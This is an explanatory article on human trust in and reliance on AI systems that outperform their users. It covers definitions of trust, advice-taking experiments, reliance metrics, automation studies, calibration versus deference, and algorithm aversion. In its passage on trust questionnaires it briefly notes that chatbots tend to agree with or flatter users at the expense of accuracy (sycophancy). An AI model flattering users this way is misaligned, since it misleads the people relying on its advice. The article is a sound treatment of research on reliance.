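# Human trust in and dependence on AI systems that outperform their users

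## What trust, reliance and dependence mean and how they are measured

Researchers in psychology, engineering, computer science and philosophy study human trust in AI. They examine how people come to trust machines, when people follow a machine's advice or hand a task over to it, and how this affects their own skill and judgement. The field grew out of work on industrial automation, such as autopilots and paper mill control systems, and now includes chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). A particular difficulty arises when the machine does the task better than its user, who must then decide how far to rely on answers they could not have produced.

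*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which experienced players teamed up with AI systems. On one type of question, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, before choosing a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. On one question, one AI teammate agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player read both explanations and said that the second system's citation, which pointed to the wording of the question, deserved more trust. The team switched to the second system's answer, which was right.

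Trust is an attitude, such as the player's view of the citation. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it, as the team did when it changed its answer. Either can occur without the other. A team might trust a system but run out of time to consult it, or distrust it but copy its answer because it has no idea of its own.

Dependence is a lasting state that cannot be detected with a single question. A person depends on a system when, without it, they can no longer manage, do markedly worse, or feel distress. One way people become dependent is through deskilling, in which they lose the ability to do a task unaided after a machine takes it over and they stop practising it.

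### Definitions of trust

According to *Trust Us*, a paper that sets out a simple model of trust in AI, researchers most often take their definition of trust from one of two works. The older, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), comes from management research. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The paper distinguishes being willing to take a risk from actually taking it, and it limits trust to parties whom the truster sees as having a will of their own. An employee who cooperates with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal shows no trust in this sense, because the employee risks very little.

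*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or an automated system, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It borrows a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own ability also affect reliance. *Trust Us* combines the two definitions by proposing that a person weighs trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, which results in trust as an intention.

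Lee and See also supplied the standard terms for comparing people's trust in a system with its capabilities. Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability, overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it.

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, most of them regard trust as reliance plus something more, and a common test for that extra element is whether failure would count as betrayal. The owner of an alarm clock that breaks may be disappointed but has no grounds to feel betrayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* summarises Karen Jones's view that people can rely on machinery but can trust only things with a will, which include firms and governments.

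Viehoff (2023) points out, however, that in ordinary speech people readily say they trust Google Maps or distrust a robot vacuum cleaner. Nguyen builds a theory on such talk in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. In one sense of the word, to trust something is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable, as a climber does with a rope. On this account, a climber whose rope fails feels something stronger than disappointment, because the rope had become part of the climber's own way of acting. Donati takes a middle position, on which dealings with autonomous systems are morally more complex than reliance on an inanimate object but do not fit the frameworks of "genuine" trust. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses a proposal by the philosophers Simion and Kelp that an artefact can be trustworthy because its functions set norms for it and it can be disposed to meet them.

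Experimenters can leave this dispute open, since Lee and See's definition concerns only what the person expects. But Nguyen's account raises a practical problem for measurement. If the most trusting users have stopped thinking about whether the system works, a questionnaire that makes them think about it may change the trust it is meant to measure.

### The advice experiment

Most laboratory studies of reliance use a design called the judge-advisor system, which psychologists first used to study human advisers. A person answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used this design with laypeople who answered science questions and doctors who made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI assistant's answer and confidence level, made a final choice, learned the correct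 answer, and then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

The answer a person gives before seeing the AI's advice matters most in this design. Without it, an experimenter cannot tell whether the AI had any influence when the person's final answer matches the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 recorded an answer before the advice appeared.

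An invented example shows how researchers use the results. A woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI adviser. Alone she would get 60 right, and the AI gets 80 right. They start with the same answer on 60 questions, 50 of them right and 10 wrong, and she keeps all of those answers. They differ on the other 40, where the AI is right on 30 and she is right on 10. She switches to the AI's answer on 18 of the 30 it gets right and on 4 of the 10 it gets wrong. Her final answers then fall into four cells.

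| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** (80) | Appropriate reliance: 68 | Under-reliance: 12 |
| **Advice is wrong** (20) | Over-reliance: 14 | Appropriate reliance: 6 |

Over-reliance is following a system when it is wrong, or giving it work that it cannot do well. Under-reliance is rejecting a system, or leaving it unused, when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. A person overrides a system by replacing its answer with their own. Researchers trace much over-reliance to automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Complacency is checking a system less when it has been reliable.

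Her final score is 74. This counts as augmentation because it is higher than the 60 she would score alone, but not as complementarity, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. Had she copied the AI every time, she would have scored 80 and over-relied on all 20 of its errors. Raees and Papangelis do not count such copying as appropriate reliance, however accurate the result, because the person merely complies. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would easily score higher than by copying, but someone who can tell only some of the time, as in this example, may score lower.

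### What each measure catches and what it misses

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the advice, which is 82% here. It overstates the AI's influence, because she had already given 60 of those 82 answers before she saw the advice. The switch rate avoids that problem by counting only the questions on which she and the AI first disagreed. She switched on 22 of 40, or 55%. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was correct. A man who switched on 12 of the 30 disagreements where the AI was right, and on all 10 where it was wrong, would have the same switch rate but finish with 62 right answers instead of her 74. Each measure appears in 8 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

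Rates of over-reliance take into account whether the AI was right, but researchers divide by different totals. The user in the table followed 14 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, which is a rate of 70%. Srinivasan and Thomason count only the wrong answers she initially disagreed with, and she followed 4 of those 10, or 40%. The formula printed in Raees and Papangelis divides the same 4 errors by all 40 initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right, which gives 10%. All three rates describe the same behaviour, so comparing over-reliance across studies means little without checking the denominators.

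Researchers disagree about how to treat the 10 questions that both she and the AI got wrong. On what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, she over-relied on the AI there too, because she ended with the same wrong answer. The "appropriateness" view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not count these questions as evidence about her reliance, because the AI changed nothing. Researchers who hold this view report the share of her own errors that she corrected when the AI offered the right answer (18 of 30) and the share of her own right answers that she kept when the AI offered a wrong one (6 of 10). Of the 22 studies, ten took the traditional view, ten took the appropriateness view, and two used a "dominance" view, which classes each outcome by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the final decision.

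When answers are numbers, experimenters use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the gap between that estimate and the advice. Someone who estimates a distance at 200 kilometres, sees an AI estimate of 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, describe it as the only common measure that works on a continuous scale. This measure doesn't account for the correct answer either. If the real distance is 210 kilometres, the person's error grew from 10 kilometres to 40 after they saw the advice, but the weight is still 0.5. The measure is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

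Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. A person who rates four statements 4, 5, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 has a mean trust score of 4. One widely used set, the Trust in Automation questionnaire, covers six aspects, including the system's competence, its predictability, the developers' intentions and the person's general readiness to trust. A score of 4 doesn't show whether the trust is calibrated, because it would be too high for a poor system and perhaps too low for an excellent one. Raees and Papangelis note that people can also report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. This matters for chatbots, which are prone to agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice (sycophancy).

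Trust scores partly predict what people do next. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These are correlations, because the doctors' trust changed with their experience of the assistant and was not randomly assigned. However, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health advice from language models, cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it.

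The reviewed experiments share several limits. In 20 of the 22, participants were crowd workers recruited online, often doing tasks far from their usual work. Most of the questions had one right answer, whereas a chatbot's reply may be partly right or a matter of taste. Most of the experiments also measured reliance on isolated decisions, so they could not detect dependence. To detect it, a researcher has to take the system away and test the person without it. Comparing those results with the person's results when using the system shows how much their performance now depends on it, and comparing them with the person's unaided results from before they started using it shows whether they have lost ability. Raees and Papangelis found that studies of reliance rarely measure deskilling.

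### Adopting an answer and delegating a task

In the advice experiment, people see the machine's answer before they decide what to do with it. Gor and colleagues call this adoption and distinguish it from delegation, in which a person lets the system act without first seeing its output. Their tournament tested both. It tested delegation with "tossup" questions, which a moderator read aloud clue by clue. Any player or AI could buzz in and answer at once, and a wrong answer barred the whole team from trying again. Players could control an AI teammate only by muting it beforehand. After the opening words of one question, about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI immediately.

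Switch rates do not apply to delegation, because a person who delegates has no AI answer to inspect and no first answer of their own to compare with it. Gor and colleagues estimated how many points each team would have scored had it muted its AIs earlier, later or never. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting, and those eight gained 79% of the points that perfect foresight would have brought them. Yet teams chose the best moment only 9% of the time, and 73% of their decisions came too late, often after the AI had lost them points. Gor and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the estimate, which is that when an AI buzzes early and gets it wrong, nobody can know whether a human teammate would have got it right.

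Muted systems still gave advice on the later questions, so a team could distrust an AI's judgement about when to speak but keep using its knowledge. Delegation depends more on trust than adoption does. Lee and See observed that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, as it does for anyone who gives an agent a long task and sees only the result.

### What "more capable than the user" can mean

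In the weakest sense, an AI outperforms its users if its average score is higher than theirs. Whether it does depends on who the users are. Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated assistant was right 71% of the time, slightly more often than the laypeople answering science questions (67%) and slightly less often than the doctors making diagnoses (74%). An AI with a higher average can also be wrong in cases where the user is right. In the trivia tournament, at least one of a team's two AIs had the right answer to 77.6% of questions. Counting the humans' first answers as well raises that to 81.2%, so on 3.6% of questions a player's first answer was right and both AIs were wrong.

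A system could also match or beat the user on every case, so that it is never wrong when the user is right. Overriding such a system would be either pointless or harmful, and the user's own answer would add no information. A system with higher average accuracy than its user does not necessarily meet this standard, though people may assume it does.

In its strongest sense, "more capable" means that the user cannot check the system's work. A user who cannot do a task may still be able to check the result, as when someone who cannot solve a hard sudoku confirms a finished one in a minute. A patient has no such test for an unfamiliar diagnosis. In cases like this the two-by-two table is hard to fill in, because someone has to know which advice was right. Participants in an experiment who learn the correct answer after each problem also get feedback that users outside the laboratory may never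 receive.

Writers on the subject hold four main views of how people should deal with a more capable system, and the woman with the 100 questions can illustrate each. The first is that her trust should match the system's reliability, so she should treat the AI as an adviser that is right 80% of the time and learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. The second is that she should defer to the better performer and accept all the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, for a score of 80. The third is that people and machines should be combined to score above 80, by drawing on the 10 questions that she got right and the AI got wrong. The fourth is that people must keep their own skill and judgement, and those who hold it worry most about whether she could still score 60 on her own after some years of using the AI.

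## The view that trust should match a system's reliability

Researchers who studied the operators of aircraft, ships and factories developed this view in the 1980s and 1990s. Bonnie Muir set out its central norm in 1987, and *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) restates it: a user's trust should correspond exactly to what the system can do.

The argument for matching trust to reliability starts from the fact that people can trust machines too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Neither urging people to trust machines more nor urging them to be sceptical would have prevented both mistakes. Lee and See therefore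 tell designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to miss failures or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers often fail to account for how rare the real danger is. Suppose a machine develops a fault in one hour out of 1,000, and its alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of normal hours. Over 1,000 hours the alarm sounds about 11 times, and about 10 of those are false. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding to experience, even though the alarm is right in 99% of hours.

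Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks were not automated. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can cause misuse and disuse, so an operator with the wrong level of trust is not always at fault.

### The pasteurisation plant experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reported four of them, and Lee and Neville Moray also published work from this line of research in 1992 and 1994. The plant had three automatic controllers, and operators could leave each one running or do its job by hand. As they worked, they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. The experimenters introduced temporary and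 lasting faults that made equipment stray from its setting. With a 20% fault, a pump set to 100 might run at about 80 or 120.

Trust fell when a fault struck and recovered after it passed, but both changes spread over several trials. Lee and Moray described the pattern with an equation. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted it for fighter cockpits, and their statement of the original comes to this:

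T(t) = 0.57 T(t−1) − 0.74 F(t) + 0.30 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10. P is the joint performance of plant and operator, as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (15%) to 4 (35%), with 0 for no fault, and t counts six-minute intervals. Trust changes gradually because 57% of its previous level carries over from one interval to the next. If performance stays at 80%, trust settles at 9.1. The equation then predicts the following response to the largest fault.

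| | Before the fault | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 | Interval 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault lasts one interval** | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| **Fault persists** | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

A real fault would usually lower performance too, and each 10-point drop in performance immediately lowers trust by a further 0.6 points. The equation also leaves out learning. Lee and See report that trust stopped declining under a lasting fault once operators understood it and learned to work around it. A fault's predictability mattered as much as its size, and a small fault with erratic effects could damage trust more than a large but constant error.

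In 1996, Muir and Moray reported two experiments on a similar simulated task. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. They used the automation they trusted and watched it less closely, and they did the work by hand where they distrusted it. This suggests that people adjust their trust to evidence. But any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function also spread to another function of the same component, though not to independent components.

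Later work supports only part of this account. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant and repeated the procedure, at first with 12 male students. Trust again grew with experience, and after a failure it recovered once the plant ran without faults. But failures had relatively little effect on trust in the plant, so the coefficients in Lee and Moray's equation may not hold for other operators.

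### Trust minus self-confidence

In the second of the 1992 experiments, whether operators switched a controller off depended on both their trust in it and their self-confidence. Operators who trusted a controller but trusted themselves more tended to take over, while those with little confidence in either might leave it running if they doubted themselves more. Lee and Moray's formula for the share of work left to the machine adds up the share left to it last time, trust minus self-confidence, the operator's general bias for or against automation, and chance. This kind of model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers, and the third experiment replicated the result under different faults. These are good fits, but the researchers fitted the model to the behaviour it explains, which is an easier test than predicting new behaviour.

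If an operator's trust follows the machine's ability and their self-confidence follows their own ability, trust will exceed self-confidence once the machine becomes better than the operator. Under the rule, the operator then shifts work to the machine, with some delay from habit and bias. The shift may be abrupt, because trust encourages use and use gives trust a chance to grow, which can push people towards fully automatic or fully manual control.

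However, the rule depends on what operators believe about their own ability and the machine's. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research in which people's decisions to switch automation on depended on trust and self-confidence but not on the automation's accuracy. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well. Someone with that bias would keep control for a while after the machine began to outperform them.

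*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) presents a mathematical model in which the delay can become permanent. The operator's preference for automatic control moves towards their estimate of the difference between the machine's capability and their own. Each observation of the machine's capability moves their estimate of it part of the way to the true value, but when they cannot observe it, the estimate drifts back to its starting point. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar works without relying on it, but people can judge a photocopier's sorting function only by using it.

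Suppose an operator performs at 70 by hand and believes the automation would perform at 60. An upgrade then raises the automation's actual performance to 90. If the operator can watch it work, and each observation closes 30% of the gap between the estimate and the actual performance, the estimate rises to 69 and then to about 75, at which point switching makes sense. If the operator can judge the automation only by using it, the estimate stays at 60 and the operator leaves it off. Delegating to an AI agent is like using the photocopier, because users must rely on it to learn how well it performs. Advice is more like the radar if users see it beside their own answers and later learn who was right. Similarly, people who always leave a task to the machine get no new information about their manual ability and may not notice if it declines.

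### What trust rests on, and how well it fits

Lee and See describe three bases for trust. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. An operator in the milk plant could watch the output, learn how a controller set the pump, and read about the controller's purpose.

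Muir expected trust in machines to grow as trust between people often does, starting with predictable behaviour, then a sense that the other party is dependable, and finally faith. Muir and Moray found that faith came first, which Lee and See attribute to operators having read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of its performance. Lee and See argue that trust grows from whatever information is available, in no fixed order, and that it tends to be stable when it has several bases but can be volatile when it has only one. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's study in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did.

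Lee and See (2004) name two qualities of good trust besides calibration, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a user's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a user rates their trust at 6 out of 10 for a system that is right 50% of the time and 7 for one that is right 95% of the time, the resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver who trusts a car's lane-keeping but not its parking shows functional specificity, and one who trusts the lane-keeping less in snow shows temporal specificity.

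### Why matching the average is not enough

Matching trust to a system's average reliability works poorly as a rule for how often to follow its advice. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time on a task with two options, and a person follows it on a random 80% of cases and picks the other option on the rest. The person is right when they follow good advice (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases) or reject bad advice (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), for a total of 68%. Always following the system would have scored 80%. With a system that is right 95% of the time, matching scores 90.5%, compared with 95% for always following it.

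People who reject some of a system's advice at random lose less accuracy if they use their own judgement on the rejected cases than if they automatically pick the other option, but they still lose some whenever they are less accurate than the system. For example, if the system is right 80% of the time and a person alone is right 60% of the time, a person who rejects a random fifth of the advice will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 76% of the time.

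A defender of calibration can reply that trust is an attitude, not a frequency of reliance. Someone who believes that a system has an 80% chance of being right should compare that with their own chance of being right, as in the rule of trust minus self-confidence. If they cannot tell one case from another, the comparison favours the system every time. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong.

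Calibration offers more than this when trust also has high resolution and changes from case to case. Suppose the system is right on 95% of 75 routine cases but only 35% of 25 unusual ones, for an overall accuracy of 80%. A person who can recognise the unusual cases, and picks the other option on those, scores 87.5%. They follow the system on 75% of cases, only slightly less often than the person who scored 68%, but they score almost 20 points higher because the advice they reject is usually wrong. The benefit therefore depends on how well trust separates the cases, and the average level of trust is a poor measure of this. Feedback experiments test whether people can learn to tell such cases apart.

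The gain from resolution shrinks as the system improves. Suppose an upgrade makes the system right on 70% of the unusual cases, while the person alone would be right on 60%. The person then has no reason to override the system on either kind of case, even if they know exactly where it is weak. Calibrated trust would lead to the same behaviour as deference. The two views still require people to know different things, because a calibrated user would notice if the system became worse at some kind of case.

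### Trusting a system the user cannot follow

Operators in the milk plant could see whether their output was good. A person who cannot check a more capable adviser's answers may have no such evidence, and may also be unable to follow the process that produced them. Lee and See recognized part of this problem in 2004. They distinguished trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, whose capabilities users can judge well enough to rely on it appropriately. Because the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand, they suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice. However, choosing the simpler system means giving up more performance as the gap in capability widens.

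Users who can judge neither a system's performance nor its process can base their trust only on its purpose. Lee and See hold that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so trust based on purpose is largely trust in the designers. Users can judge from a system's purpose whether it was meant to do a task, but not whether it succeeds, because a company may intend its medical system to be accurate and still build a poor one.

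People already face this problem with human experts, and institutions help them with it. Lee and See note that the education and regulation behind the engineering profession lead people to trust engineers whose individual ability they have never seen. Testing and certification could similarly support trust in AI, since the person who checks a system need not be the person who uses it. But assurances based on normal operation may fail in abnormal conditions, and second-hand information can mislead. In one experiment, people had become slower to respond to an alarm that gave false warnings, and a rumour that understated how often this happened counteracted the slowdown.

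A published track record gives users better evidence, but an overall figure supports only an average level of trust. A doctor who knows that a system reads 92% of scans correctly does not know whether today's scan is one of the other 8%. Lee and See recommend showing how past performance varied with the situation, and they cite air traffic controllers whose trust became more appropriate after training on when their decision aids were reliable. A record broken down by type of case can replace some direct experience if someone can establish the right answers and new cases resemble the old ones. A very good record may also lead users to stop checking the system's answers.

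### Decisions without a settled right answer

For some decisions, there can be no record of a system's reliability. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have applied trust calibration to problems it doesn't suit. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. The tool deserved trust about the distance, but that doesn't settle whether the hiker decided well. Waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker might have been better.

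Their argument uses a distinction from decision theory. In a "small-world" problem, the decision-maker can list the options and the possible outcomes of each, even if some of the probabilities are unknown. In a "large-world" problem, the decision-maker cannot make such a list and may also be unsure of their own goals. Calibration requires a way to tell which outputs are correct, a stable standard for judging the system, and a fixed set of options and objectives. A person deciding whether to leave a secure job for more meaningful work may have none of these. If a conversation with an AI changes how much they value security, they may then judge its advice by a standard that the AI helped to set.

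Benk and Sokol say that research on calibration mostly reduces the decision to whether to accept a single recommendation. They see acting on an AI's recommendation as a form of delegation, which is only one of several ways to manage uncertainty, along with others such as following a rule or moving in small steps. They propose that AI could, besides recommending an option, help people choose how to decide and work out which goals and alternatives matter.

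Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs a better formal basis. Guo and colleagues supplied one in 2024, using statistical decision theory to define ideal reliance. Benk and Sokol answer that this approach assumes people already know how much they value each outcome, so it works only once the decision problem is settled. They also admit that judging a decision by how someone made it is difficult to defend in some cases, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

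Lee and See's theory can explain part of the hiker's mistake. With high functional specificity, the hiker would have trusted the tool about distance but not about safety. Such specificity does not help when the person's own goals are unsettled, and Benk and Sokol's objection is strong in those cases. They do not reject calibration for well-defined problems, such as keeping a milk plant running. Their alternative still leaves a place for trust, because a hiker who lets an AI help define the problem must judge whether to accept its account of what matters.

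## The view that people should defer to a system that outperforms them

Some researchers argue that when a problem has a settled right answer and a machine finds it more often than people do, people should go beyond calibrated trust and adopt the machine's answers, including those they disagree with. The view is older than modern AI and grew out of comparisons between experts and simple formulas.

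### Clinical and statistical prediction

In clinical prediction, an expert studies a case and forms an overall judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the facts of the case, using weights fitted to past cases. An admissions officer, for example, can read each application and guess how well the applicant will do, or put the applicant's test score, work experience and interview rating into a formula based on former students' results.

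According to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954, covering outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and showed that formulas made better forecasts than people. Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that simple linear models, which add up a few weighted facts, beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at forecasting graduate students' success. In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Experts often matched the formulas, but did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

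One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same facts the same weight every time, while an expert may judge the same file differently on different days. Another is that its weights can come from hundreds of recorded outcomes, while many experts never learn how most of their cases turned out. These advantages depend on someone having recorded the outcomes and on new cases resembling the old ones.

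Someone could accept all this and still want the expert to make the final decision, to correct the formula's errors. Meehl described a case where overruling the formula would be right. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, and the formula has no variable for that. Defenders of deference reply that experts believe they have found such an exception far more often than they really have. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and performed worse.

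### The override condition

Simple arithmetic shows how good a person's overrides must be. Suppose a task has two options, so that overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. Let a be the system's accuracy, h the share of its wrong answers that the person overrides, and f the share of its right answers that the person overrides. The final answer is right if the system was right and the person left it alone, or if the system was wrong and the person stepped in:

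joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

This is higher than a only if the gain from corrected errors, (1 − a)h, is larger than the loss from spoiled right answers, af. Rearranging gives the override condition:

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The left side measures how well the person separates the system's wrong answers from its right ones, and the right side is the odds that the system is right. Someone who overrides at random has a ratio of 1 and helps only if the system is right less than half the time. For the woman with the 100 questions, h was 6/20 and f was 12/80, which gives a ratio of 2. Because the system was right 80% of the time, she needed a ratio above 4, so she would have done better by copying it.

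A far more discerning person might override 60% of a system's wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, a ratio of 6. The table shows the results over 1,000 answers.

| System's accuracy | Ratio needed to help | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 180 | 70 | 81% |
| 85.7% (6/7) | 6 | 86 | 86 | 85.7% |
| 95% | 19 | 30 | 95 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 6 | 99 | 89.7% |

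This person raises the weakest system's accuracy by 11 points, makes no difference to a system with an accuracy of 6/7, and lowers the 95% system's accuracy by 6.5 points. They catch the same share of errors in every row, but the better systems make fewer errors to catch. To improve on the 95% system while still catching 60% of its errors, they would have to override fewer than about 3.2% of its right answers.

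A person who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve on it by overriding it, as in the first row, so the condition alone does not show that people should never override a better performer. Defenders of deference also need the claim that people's ratios are usually too low. The values of h and f may also change as a system improves. Its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which lowers h, or they may be strange blunders that anyone would notice, which raises it. Experiments and field data on human involvement test whether people meet the condition in practice.

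The calculation also changes when a task has more than two options, because a person who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. Overriding then has to be more selective to improve accuracy. The condition also treats all errors as equally bad, though in real tasks some are worse than others. If the errors that the person in the table corrects are on average more than 3.2 times as harmful as the ones they introduce, their overrides of the 95% system do more good than harm, even though they lower its accuracy. A doctor who overrides a system only to order one more test might be in this position.

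### How people respond to better predictors

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would choose the better predictor when money depended on it. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played MBA admissions officers. They and a statistical model used the same data to forecast how real students had ranked among their classmates on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect, employer prestige and later success at work. Before the main task, one group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw how accurate the model was, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

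All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile. They had to choose one or the other for all ten students.

The model outperformed the people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. This happened whether the alternative was the participant's own forecasts or a stranger's. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and attribute it to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Five percentiles is a narrow margin of error, so participants probably saw even a good model miss often. Muir and Moray's plant operators likewise lost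 trust over harmless faults.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency with a different design. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. The true weight was 164. Some participants read that the estimate was the average from people in an earlier experiment, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate with the algorithm label and 30% with the human one, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds would therefore move to about 150 with the algorithm label and 147 with the human one.

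The same preference appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted how one person would rate another as a romantic partner. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers to guess the result of the romantic experiment, the researchers expected the reverse. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

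Even the participants who favoured the algorithm relied on it too little. Logg and colleagues note that people should generally move their own estimates about halfway towards that of one randomly chosen person, but typically move them only 30% to 35% of the way. The advice in the photograph experiment was the average of 415 people's estimates, which deserves much more weight than one person's.

### Reconciling aversion and appreciation

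The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the control groups of the 2015 studies, where participants had seen no forecasts from the algorithm or the human, more people chose the algorithm. Those studies therefore showed that seeing an algorithm err makes people less willing to use it, although later papers often cite them for the broader claim that people start out averse to algorithms.

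The studies also made different comparisons. Most participants in the 2015 experiments weighed a model against their own judgement, which people tend to overvalue relative to any adviser's, human or machine. Logg and colleagues removed that bias by comparing two advisers who gave identical advice. In 2021, Hou and Jung produced aversion in one experiment and appreciation in another by changing only how they described the human and the algorithm, and the difference depended on how competent each one seemed.

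Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge reported in 2019 that patients always prefer a human medical provider to an AI one. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data and found that this held only when the two had equally good records. When patients knew that the AI had performed better, they clearly preferred it. People may therefore become more willing to rely on a system after reading a summary of its record and less willing after seeing it make a run of mistakes, even if both reflect the same accuracy.

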